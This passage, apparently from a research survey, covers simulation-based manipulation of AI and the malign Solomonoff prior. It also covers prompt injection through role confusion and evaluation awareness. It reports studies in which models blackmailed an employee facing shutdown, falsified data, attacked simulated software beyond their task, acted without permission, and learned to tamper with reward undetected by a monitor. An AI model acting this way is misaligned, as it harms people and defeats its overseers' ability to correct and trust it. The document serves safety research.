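- The AI compares the expected numbers of real and simulated copies. There is one real copy either way and an average of $0.1 \times 999 = 99.9$ simulated ones, so the probability that it is the real AI is $1/100.9$, or about 1 percent.

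Under the first rule, extra copies can never raise the probability of a simulation above 10 percent, but under the second, a simulator can overcome almost any initial doubt by running more copies. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on which rule the AI uses, and many designers might never think to specify one.

An AI that weights explanations by simplicity, as AIXI does, starts from the length of the shortest program for each explanation, not from the number of simulated copies. Each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so if the simulation explanation is 10 bits longer than the ordinary one, the odds against it are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1.

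A simulator can't easily improve these odds by running 1,024 copies of the AI. A program that explains the AI's observations also has to include an address specifying which copy receives them, and in general it takes 10 bits to single out one copy from 1,024. This divides each copy's weight by 1,024, so their combined weight is about the same as that of a single copy that needed no address. But the real AI needs an address in our universe too, and much of the later debate is about which address is longer.

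The 10-bit difference also depends on the programming language used to write the two explanations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that program lengths vary with the choice of *universal Turing machine*, which is in effect the language. AIs that use different languages make increasingly similar predictions as they see more data. However, if a simulator shows the AI exactly what it would see in reality, the data can't change the relative weights of the two explanations, so the choice of language continues to affect them.

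### Nelson's deterrence proposal

Nelson described the idea in blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In the main example, Alice would build a friendly AI if she got the chance, and Bob would accidentally build a version of AIXI that cares only about its reward. They toss a coin to decide who goes first. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will simulate the AI Bob would have built, with the same observations, and cut off its reward unless it treats people well.

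If Bob wins, his AI can't tell whether it is the real one or Alice's simulation. Nelson assigns these rewards:

| What the AI does | If it is real | If it is in Alice's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over and ignores people's interests | 1 | 0 |
| Secures its reward but treats people well | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The AI should treat people well if it thinks there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that it is in the simulation. Nelson calculates its odds from $L$, the length of each explanation in bits:

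$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{simulation})}{P(\text{real})} = L(\text{real}) - L(\text{simulation}).$$

The proposal works as long as the simulation explanation is less than about 10 bits longer. At exactly 10 bits, the probability is 1 in 1,025, which is slightly too low. Nelson thought the two explanations would have similar lengths because they are identical up to the coin toss. The main difference is that one specifies "the first powerful AI" and the other "the second powerful AI".

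Nelson listed ways this could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering that it might be in a simulation. Its builders might have programmed it to assume its world was real, or evolution might have favoured AIs that acted on that assumption. It might refuse on principle to let anyone manipulate it, or care only about things outside any simulation. It might also create simulated copies of itself, as Dr. Evil could. Nelson thought success was unlikely but worth attempting given the stakes. If the simulator has bad aims, some of these obstacles could serve as defences.

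### Few errors or many

Christiano (2015) argues in *We can imagine two regimes* that the danger depends on how strongly the AI believes it is in a simulation. If the belief is weak, the AI makes a few errors and people correct them. The designers still have to ensure that a few errors can't do serious harm, which is difficult because many AIs could make the same error at once. If the AI is perhaps 99.999 percent sure, it could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano considers this a failure of learning, because an AI that has expected a simulation a hundred times and been wrong every time should learn that it isn't in one.

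How fast it learns depends on what it expects a simulator to do. An AI that is 99.999 percent sure it is in a simulation starts with odds of about 100,000 to 1. If it expects a simulator to interfere visibly with half of its decisions, each uneventful decision halves the odds, and after 17 it will consider reality more likely. If it expects interference with one decision in a million, it will need about 11.5 million decisions. If it thinks the simulator has only given its programmers different wishes, with no visible effect, it will learn nothing from uneventful decisions.

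Yudkowsky questioned whether the AI's belief that it is in a simulation is an error. He argued that if the AI is vulnerable only when it correctly predicts that superintelligences will run millions of simulations, then the simulations exist, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs won't help. Christiano responded that giving equal weight to every copy is a critical failure of learning, and that calling the resulting beliefs "true" or "false" assumes too much philosophy. He also said that AIXI would not weight copies this way, because it compares every method of prediction, including simple ones that reject the simulation argument. He was unsure whether AIXI would assign a probability of 50 percent or 99.999 percent to being in a simulation, but expected it to stay well short of near-total certainty.

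Whether an AI should believe it is in a simulation may depend on the standard used to judge the belief. If all 1,000 copies believe they are in a simulation, 999 of them are right. But the one that is wrong is the only one that can harm the real programmers, who would accept 999 copies wrongly believing they are in the real world if that made the real one behave correctly. The programmers can therefore have reason not to want the AI to hold a belief that is accurate for most copies.

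### Simulators inside a simple program

The *Solomonoff prior* is the ideal version of a preference for simple explanations. It gives a string of data, $s$, the total weight of all programs that print it:

$$P(s) = \sum_{q \text{ prints } s} 2^{-|q|}.$$

Here $|q|$ is the length of program $q$. Christiano argued that this prior is "malign" because some of the simplest programs that predict our data contain civilisations with their own aims. Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

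Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings, and another could simulate our whole universe and find the person in it. A third could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types. The prior favors shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run, and the third program might be the shortest if the other universe has simpler laws than ours.

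Xu compares this to an awkward version of the programming language Python in which every letter of a command has to appear ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in that language is to write it in ordinary Python and add one awkward command that runs it.

The inhabitants of the simpler universe could work out that their behaviour affects the prior's predictions. They could predict the typing correctly for years so that their predictions gain weight, then give a false one when someone in our universe is about to make an important decision.

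Xu estimates that about 16 bytes might be enough to describe a universe that produces intelligent life. This is based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow very simple rules. By comparison, Xu guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is using a particular version of the prior to make an important decision. The simulators could also focus on places where they would gain something. Xu guesses that they might care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand, which would give them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits. Xu acknowledges that all of these numbers are rough guesses.

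Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program describes a simple universe whose inhabitants decide to lie, so nobody has to write the lie into it. Civilisations with different aims also need not cancel each other out. If a hundred of them were equally influential, each could interfere with a probability of 1 percent, which would give each a hundredth of the influence on average.

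Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" Is a Special Case of a Simpler Argument* that the problem doesn't require this prior. Suppose people ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands. By any ordinary calculation, they should fight, but the oracle thinks it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute and whose makers want to influence oracles like it. It expects more civilisations to share the aliens' values than human values, so it expects the simulators to show a satisfied president only if people give in, and it advises them to surrender.

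The oracle and the people also have different evidence about their own situations. A farmer whose planet the aliens are about to take can reason that a simulator interested only in oracles would have little reason to simulate a farmer in detail. The oracle can accept that this is good reasoning for the farmer and still doubt that the farmer exists.

### What the attacker would need

The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so the simulators can't calculate exactly what they are trying to influence. They would have to reason about an approximation, and influencing their own universe's contribution to the ideal prior might not influence the prediction method people actually use. A practical method would probably favour fast programs, and a program that has to run an entire universe before making a prediction would be extremely slow. The simulators' task is also circular, because they would have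 to predict a predictor that is modelling them.

However, one can often influence something without being able to calculate it exactly. Chess programs, for example, choose good moves with only a crude model of their opponent. Whether crude reasoning would be enough for the simulators is an open question, and the answer may determine whether the argument matters in practice.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls our universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. He used to think that a good method of prediction would give the simulators as much weight as they deserved. He changed his mind because the Solomonoff prior does not assume that something in the universe is computing its predictions. Under this prior, a hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from an inhabited planet and not, for example, from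 the inside of a star. If the data come from simulators who care only about decision-makers, much of that information is already implied. The question is then roughly whether describing Adversaria's physics takes more bits than this saves.

Wyeth still doubts the attack because Adversaria would have to meet many requirements:

- Its laws have to be simple.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program included a description of intelligence, it would be simpler to use that description to find the predictor in our universe.
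- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, since specifying a very late moment may take too many bits.
- Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing universes they can never contact.
- They need a lot of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other attackers, who would be hard to predict.

Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, or the attackers would need to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's AI must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

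Wyeth thinks Adversaria would have no great advantage over other explanations even if it met every requirement, and that its weight would fall as time passed without interference. In an earlier comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai suggested that the simulators could avoid this decline by stopping each simulation after interfering with it and starting a new one from a copy in which they hadn't interfered. Wyeth still expects interference to become rare eventually, because a short program can single out only so many moments. But that could take a very long time, and an AI might worry about interference in important decisions for many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

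Xu points out that only one suitable universe has to exist, so a long list of requirements is less reassuring than it looks. But that universe also has to be simple enough to compete with ordinary explanations, and nobody has shown that any universe is both suitable and simple enough.

### Whether values over inputs escape

The signal from Yudkowsky's switch arrives regardless of what the AI believes about who pressed it. This protects a mechanism that responds automatically to current input, such as one that shuts the AI down when the signal arrives.

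It does not protect an AI that chooses its actions to get good inputs, because such an AI has to forecast its future inputs and can't choose those it has already received. Nelson's proposal was aimed at this kind of AI, whose values are observation-anchored. Suppose the AI is 99.9 percent sure that it is in a simulation where obeying the simulator earns a reward of 1 and disobeying earns 0. If it is in the real world, the rewards are reversed. It expects 0.999 from obeying and 0.001 from disobeying, so it obeys. Its programmers control the real reward, but they can withhold it only after the AI has acted.

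The same problem affects an AI that imitates people. In Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano describes an assistant that predicts what its user would do and does it. In a randomly chosen 1% of tasks, a person makes the decision instead, and the assistant learns from that decision. The assistant then receives a message telling it to run a program that will create $N$ copies of it. In the copies, another program will take the person's place and always choose to run the program from the message.

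A person would delete the message. But the assistant predicts whatever decision would come through the usual channel, and in a copy that decision is to run the program. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that somebody is already running this attack and $p$ the probability that the assistant runs the program. The copies then exist with probability $q = \varepsilon + p - \varepsilon p$. If the assistant sets $p$ to its probability of being a copy, it gets

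$$p = q\,\frac{N}{N+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\varepsilon N}{1+\varepsilon N}.$$

If the chance that an attack exists is one in a million and the message promises a billion copies, $p$ is about 99.9 percent. The assistant's willingness to run the program makes the copies more likely, which in turn makes it more willing. The assistant only had to predict an input and never had to identify its user's wishes.

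Asking a model to predict an improbable observation can cause a similar failure without any distant simulators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model that predicts what people would see if some event happened. Suppose its users ask what they would read if somebody published a complete solution to AI alignment next year. The model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people finding a solution by then, and 1 in 1,000 to a malicious superintelligence already existing that would fake one. The fake is about ten times as likely, so the model will probably predict a text designed to manipulate its readers.

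| What the AI relies on | What a simulator could change | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| An input it is receiving now | Nothing, because the input has arrived whatever caused it | Send the signal |
| A forecast of future input or reward | The forecast | Provide the real input, perhaps too late |
| A belief about what caused its input | The belief, even if no input ever changes | Provide evidence, which the AI may attribute to the simulator |

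Observation-anchored values still have one advantage. To influence an AI that values its future reward, a simulator must make it expect different rewards from different actions. The real AI can compare the rewards it expected with those it receives, and may learn from the difference if its first mistake isn't irreversible. An AI with cause-anchored values may not get that chance, because a simulator could leave every keystroke and image unchanged and alter only what the programmers privately want. Nothing the AI observed would then be evidence that it was mistaken.

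### Possible defences

The most direct defence is to keep the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends this for any AI whose values and robustness its designers don't trust completely. Yudkowsky also worries that an AI that models a hostile mind in enough detail might in effect be running that mind, or might give in to blackmail from it. He knows of no task that would require a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, but ordinary curiosity could lead it to do so. For example, an AI that wonders why astronomers have found no aliens will soon consider what advanced aliens would do.

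Christiano thought it fairly futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can easily imagine. He also worried that researchers would dismiss all of AI safety if its advocates raised strange problems like this one. Yudkowsky agreed that he would not begin with it when talking to sceptics. But he thought an AI with deliberately limited goals could be especially vulnerable, because it might use only a fraction of its intelligence while the hostile mind it was modelling had no such limits.

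Another defence is to build an AI that ignores all simulated rewards and punishments. A simulator that can predict this has no reason to run the simulations. Some commenters on Wyeth's essay think a better decision theory would provide this protection. Others reply that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that a malign explanation would look to the agent like any other belief.

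Refusing threats is easier to define than resisting this attack. Dr. Evil knows that someone is threatening him, and he could decide in advance never to surrender to threats. But Yudkowsky's AI may receive no threat. It thinks it is doing exactly what its programmers want, but it is wrong about who its programmers are. Its designers would have to tell it to disregard a simulator's influence on the facts, as well as any rewards or punishments the simulator offers.

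Matolcsi suggests considering how much each decision matters as well as how likely each situation is. Suppose the AI assigns only a 0.1 percent chance to being in the real world, where a good decision is worth a million units. In a simulation that takes little compute, obeying the simulator is worth one unit. Acting as if the world is real then has an expected value of 1,000, compared with 0.999 for obeying. This comparison would have stopped the oracle from recommending surrender. It becomes less reliable if the simulator can offer large rewards outside the simulation, or if the AI is still learning what to value from the people around it. If the simulator can also affect what the AI thinks is worth a million units, comparing the stakes no longer protects the real programmers.

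Christiano's essay on inductive definitions suggests several more ordinary defences:

- **Training.** Developers could run many copies of an AI and train it to predict what will happen on the one computer that counts as real. But an attacker might simulate the whole training process, including that computer.
- **An explicit standard.** If the AI had a program that predicted human judgment accurately, it could consult that program instead of wondering who was at the keyboard. It would still have to know that nobody had tampered with the program.
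- **Shared corrections.** If a million AIs make similar decisions at once, people can check some of them and quickly pass the corrections to all the others. Dangerous actions would have to be slow enough for the corrections to arrive in time.
- **A watchdog.** A second system could ask a person whenever it saw even a 0.0001 percent chance that the user would consider an action a critical failure. The watchdog might also believe that it was probably in a simulation, but it would only have to leave a one-in-a-million chance that it was not. That is roughly the chance of 20 coin tosses all landing heads.

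Christiano saw no single way to rule out the attack, but he expected these measures to be enough together. He also thought even fairly weak AIs would show signs of the problem long before it became catastrophic. He thought the most promising defence was to understand how an AI reasons. Designers could then build an AI that knows simulated copies of it might exist but doesn't let that affect its work, much as an assistant answering an email doesn't first estimate the odds that the sender is real. Tests of behaviour alone might not show whether they had succeeded, because an AI that took simulators seriously could behave normally until it faced a decision important enough for a simulator to care about.

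## What current models believe about who is speaking and what is real

Language models already face ordinary versions of the problem that simulators pose. A model that follows its user's instructions has to work out which text the user wrote, and one that reads a company's emails has to treat them as either real or part of a test. Researchers can change a model's beliefs about who wrote the text and whether the situation is real, then measure what the model does next.

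These experiments resemble probable environment hacking in that a different belief about what caused its input can lead a model to act differently, even when its instructions stay the same. But they don't test probable environment hacking itself, since they involve no distant superintelligence and no counting of copies. The researchers also don't compare their results with Yudkowsky's argument.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

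A model's input is a single stream of text. It can contain rules from the developer or the operator (the business that built the product), the user's requests, web pages the model has opened, and the model's own earlier reasoning. Software outside the model puts special markers around each message to show its *role*, such as "system", "user" or "tool output".

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks these sources to determine which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's *privilege* as its level of authority, which depends on how much the system's designer trusts its source. Typically, the system prompt outranks the user, and the model may use information from a web page but should never follow instructions in it.

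*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states the rule precisely. If $I$ is the set of all instructions in the input and $\ell_i$ is the privilege of instruction $i$, the model should follow

$$A = I \setminus \{\, i : \text{some } j \in I \text{ conflicts with } i \text{ and } \ell_j \succ \ell_i \,\}.$$

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email a private file to a stranger. The user never forbade this, but it counts as a conflict because it goes beyond what they authorised. The page has lower privilege than the user, so the model should ignore the instruction. But if the model mistakes the instruction for something the user wrote, it treats both instructions as having the same privilege, so it can apply the hierarchy correctly and still leak the file.

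Keeping the channels separate is meant to prevent this mistake. If only the developer's software can produce the markers, a web page can't change its own label. But a reliable label helps only if the model uses it, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists several ways to make models pay more attention to the source, including attaching source information to the internal representation of each piece of text and training models to ignore instructions embedded in data.

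### Judging speakers by how they sound

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured who a model takes to be speaking. They put the same passages of web text inside the markers for five roles and trained probes to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only how the markers changed that activity.

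In a conversation about gardening, the probes scored the model's reasoning 85 percent as reasoning with the correct markers, 83 percent with no markers, and 85 percent when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user. The style of the text was enough for the probes to identify it as reasoning, even when the markers were wrong.

The same happened with text from users, which matters more for agents that read web pages. When Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output, the messages still scored 76 to 88 percent as user text across four models.

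This confusion predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the malicious command stayed the same while the surrounding text varied. The success rate was 2 percent in the group where the command registered least as user text and 70 percent in the group where it registered most as user text.

The surrounding text might also have made the command more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues have better evidence from attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they reworded the forged text so that it made the same argument but no longer resembled the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The models had been responding mainly to whose reasoning it seemed to be, and hardly at all to how good it was. The probe results come from moderately sized models, though, so the largest models may track sources better.

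### How often forged instructions work

A model can resist a forged instruction by identifying where the text came from, or by matching it to attacks from training. Only the first method should carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on matching familiar attacks. They cite 2025 research in which human attackers regularly reached a 100 percent success rate against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

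More recent models are much harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks hidden in third-party content, up from an earlier 96.23 percent. It also resisted 99.99 percent of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI produced these tests with the same kind of automated attacker it uses in training, so the results may overstate the model's safety.

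The company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks of its own. It estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra failed against 0.21 percent of attacks, as in OpenAI's test, and the attempts were independent, the chance would be

$$1 - 0.9979^{15} \approx 3.1\%.$$

Gray Swan's attacks were therefore more effective than OpenAI's figure suggests. An attacker who can keep trying also has a better chance of succeeding than the single-attempt success rate.

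Some failures have little to do with recognising the speaker. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with an ordinary browsing task could find a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them 52 percent of the time, while Astra never did. In simulations run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, Astra often asked its user for permission before a risky step. In 27 percent of cases it received only automated replies and went ahead without permission. Its reasoning sometimes identified the replies as automated, and in those cases a better ability to recognise the speaker would not have helped.

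### Blackmail in a simulated company

A model can also know who is speaking and be wrong about whether the situation is real. In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Its paper *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models which normally refused harmful requests sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals required it. In one scenario, a model learns from company emails that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 96 percent of runs.

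In another version, the researchers had Claude say whether it thought the scenario was real. Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports that Claude blackmailed the employee in 55 percent of the runs where it said it was really deployed, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. Both figures are well below 96 percent, so raising the question may have discouraged blackmail.

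The gap is large, but the belief may not have caused it. The model sorted its own runs into the two groups, and whatever made it suspicious in some of them could also have made it more careful. A model might even choose an action first and then describe the situation to fit it. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter has to change the belief while keeping the scenario the same.

### Changing the belief directly

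*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to produce a particular marker when it believed it was being evaluated. When they stated in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared on every set of prompts. Telling the model that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models.

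The statement reached the model through its most trusted channel, so the model's belief about the scene depended partly on who it thought was describing it. Someone who could forge text from that channel might be able to change both beliefs at once, although the experiment did not try this.

The researchers also used *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. To find what to change, they need a pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) checks such patterns on prompts that weren't used to find them, by measuring each pattern's average strength across a prompt. In the experiment with the marker, steering worked less well than telling the model that it was not in a test.

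Steering can still change more than a marker. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues in which steering weakened behaviour that depended on noticing a test and made a model act more as it would in deployment. Such results are better evidence of a causal effect than Claude's own account of its situation is, but steering may also alter other things that influence the model's behaviour.

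### Where the suspicion comes from

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks how often o3 reasoned about how somebody might grade or monitor it, beyond what the scenario described. The paper calls this *metagaming* and follows it through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. At the start of that period, o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2 percent of such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6 percent, even though the training included no alignment tasks. Earlier work had found that these thoughts affected how often o3 misbehaved.

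Spotting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. A model can correctly conclude that it is in an alignment test but wrongly think the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. In several of OpenAI's scenarios, misbehaviour stayed common while metagaming increased.

Further training can also make the reasoning harder to see. In a task that gave o3 an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between the late stage of this training and release. OpenAI could not tell whether o3 had learned to be honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it expects monitoring could misbehave wherever it thinks nobody keeps records.

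### Test awareness in the latest models

Public attention to the problem grew in October 2025, when *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The model told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." OpenAI's figures for newer models come from Apollo Research's tests, which used scenarios designed to provoke deception and sabotage, and from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools.

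| Setting | Model | Runs whose written reasoning showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

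In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to study it.

The replayed tasks are somewhat more reassuring. Astra's actions led to 53 percent fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol's, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Stated awareness of a test therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unstated awareness still could. The Jerusalem Post reports that when Anthropic translated its models' internal activity into text during simulated blackmail tests, the text sometimes indicated that a model had recognised the test without saying so.

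The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as relayed by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence that the two models behave similarly outside tests. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That is plausible for artificial scenarios, but a comparison of two models can't establish it.

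More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from AISI staff's real use of a coding agent and reran them in a test environment. Four models were close to chance at telling these tests from real use. Running the same tasks in both settings also shows whether the task or the environment makes a model suspicious. If an odd task would make the model just as suspicious in real use, the test can still predict its behavior there.

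### When a model thinks nothing is at stake

Believing that a scene is fake can also make harmful behaviour more likely. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which Astra had to solve difficult security challenges and seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects to get a solution in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

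Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes noticed flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that the targets were imaginary, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But according to OpenAI's card, other companies' models in earlier security incidents had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their assigned tasks.

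A simple calculation shows how one set of values can produce either action. Suppose a model gives a value of 1 to an attack that solves its task in a simulation, and −20 to the same attack on a real project. If $p$ is its probability that the project is simulated, it attacks when

$$p - 20(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{so when}\qquad p > \frac{20}{21} \approx 95\%.$$

The same numbers apply to obeying a command to delete a folder, which is worth 1 if the user wrote the command and −20 if a stranger did. In both cases, evidence that raises $p$ from 90 to 97 percent changes the action without changing the values. Real models may not calculate anything like this, but the pattern is the same as in Yudkowsky's example of programmers who seem to want paperclips.

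Claude's blackmail does not fit this calculation, because Claude blackmailed the employee less often when it thought nobody real would suffer. If the belief caused the difference, Claude's restraint may have come partly from wanting to do what the testers approved of. A model that cared only about the employee would have had more reason to hold back when it thought he was real.

### What people can check

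A forger has to get text into the model's input, for example through an email or a web page, so a developer can guard against this by restricting what the model reads. A tester controls the entire input and needs no forgery. Yudkowsky's distant superintelligence has no access to the input and relies on the AI to think of the simulations by itself.

Forged instructions are also the easiest of the three to check from outside. The software that assembles the input can identify the channel each message came through, and an agent can ask the user for confirmation through a channel that web pages can't write to. A model can't check in this way whether it is being tested, because the simulator can also fake the response to any query the model sends. The developers know whether it is a test, but they often have a reason to hide this from the model.

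Correcting a model about a forged message makes its beliefs more accurate, but persuading a model in a test that it is really deployed makes them less accurate, even if it helps researchers see how the model would otherwise behave. Each time developers mislead a model this way, they give later models more reason to doubt such assurances, including true ones.

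## Designs that limit both kinds of failure

Besides choosing what an agent values, builders can choose where its feedback comes from, how far ahead it plans, and which of its actions need a person's consent. Several designs use these choices to remove the agent's reason to tamper or to limit the damage when its beliefs are wrong.

### When a reward is the only evidence about itself

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. They model such cases as a *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*, a world of states and actions in which the observed reward may differ from the true one:

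$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The true reward in state $s$ is $\dot R(s)$, the reward the agent observes there is $\hat R(s)$, and $C_s$ is the corruption that turns the true reward into the observed one. $C_s$ changes nothing in most states, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.3 for baking a cake. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.7, with a fault that turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$. Both explanations predict the same observations, so the robot can't learn from experience which is correct, and any choice that increases its true reward under one explanation reduces it by the same amount under the other. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth. If corruption can take any form,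 every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that wants the true reward and treats the observed reward as evidence of it. Both can fail even if only two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can lose an average of 0.99 true reward per step out of a possible 1. The second agent's values are defined by what causes its observations, and it has no wish to corrupt anything. But it can't learn which states are corrupt, so it may settle in one of them for good.

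### Feedback about somewhere else

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the sensor is broken. But in the kitchen, it could ask a person whether showering is a good use of its time. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback *decoupled* because the agent can learn the reward of a state it is not in.

Suppose there are two states, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. Both states give it the same values, 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either value were wrong, both states would be corrupt, so both values must be right. An ordinary agent sees only the 0 in the first state and the 1 in the second, so it can rule out just one of the four possible combinations, the one in which both numbers are wrong.

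If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the reward of any state that it hears about from more than $2q$ states, because a majority of the reports must be right. With three corrupt states, seven reports are enough. A single report is enough if it comes from a state that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues suggest careful human evaluations and stories as sources, since both can describe situations far from the agent. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

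The voting works only if errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. If every storyteller shares the same mistaken belief about showers, more stories won't help. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but an agent inside a delusion box would not know this.

If no other feedback is available, designers can make the agent less thorough in maximising reward. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and good states are common, an agent with a suitable threshold loses at most about 0.06 reward per step. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with four good squares worth 0.9 and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. A standard learner observed an average reward of 0.924 but earned a true reward of 0.009. The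 best quantilising agent observed 0.915 and earned 0.765. With only one good square, the best quantilising agent earned just 0.378, because picking at random is safe only when good options outnumber corrupt ones.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, brought decoupled feedback to neural networks. Their agents learn from *approval*, a person's judgment of how good an action is, including its long-term effects. At each step, the agent does the following:

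1. It draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to take and one to ask about.
2. It takes the first action, $a$, and asks for approval of the second, $k$.
3. It receives the approval of $k$, plus any error that taking $a$ has introduced.
4. It makes $k$ more or less likely in future, depending on the number it received.

The last step changes the policy's parameters, $\theta$, by

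$$\alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step, $\delta(s,k)$ is the person's true approval of $k$, and $c_{s'}$ is the error in the state that $a$ led to.

Suppose a person gives working an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, and tampering adds 10 to the number the agent receives. A standard agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that works half the time and tampers half the time gets an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering. Tampering has raised both averages by 5, so the agent still learns to work.

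Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor stored the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing a block.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
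| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent was presumably accidental. Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval, before any decoupling. Agents trained on approval look only one step ahead, so they tampered when they came across a block but did not seek one out.

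The detector's failure is more worrying. It had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

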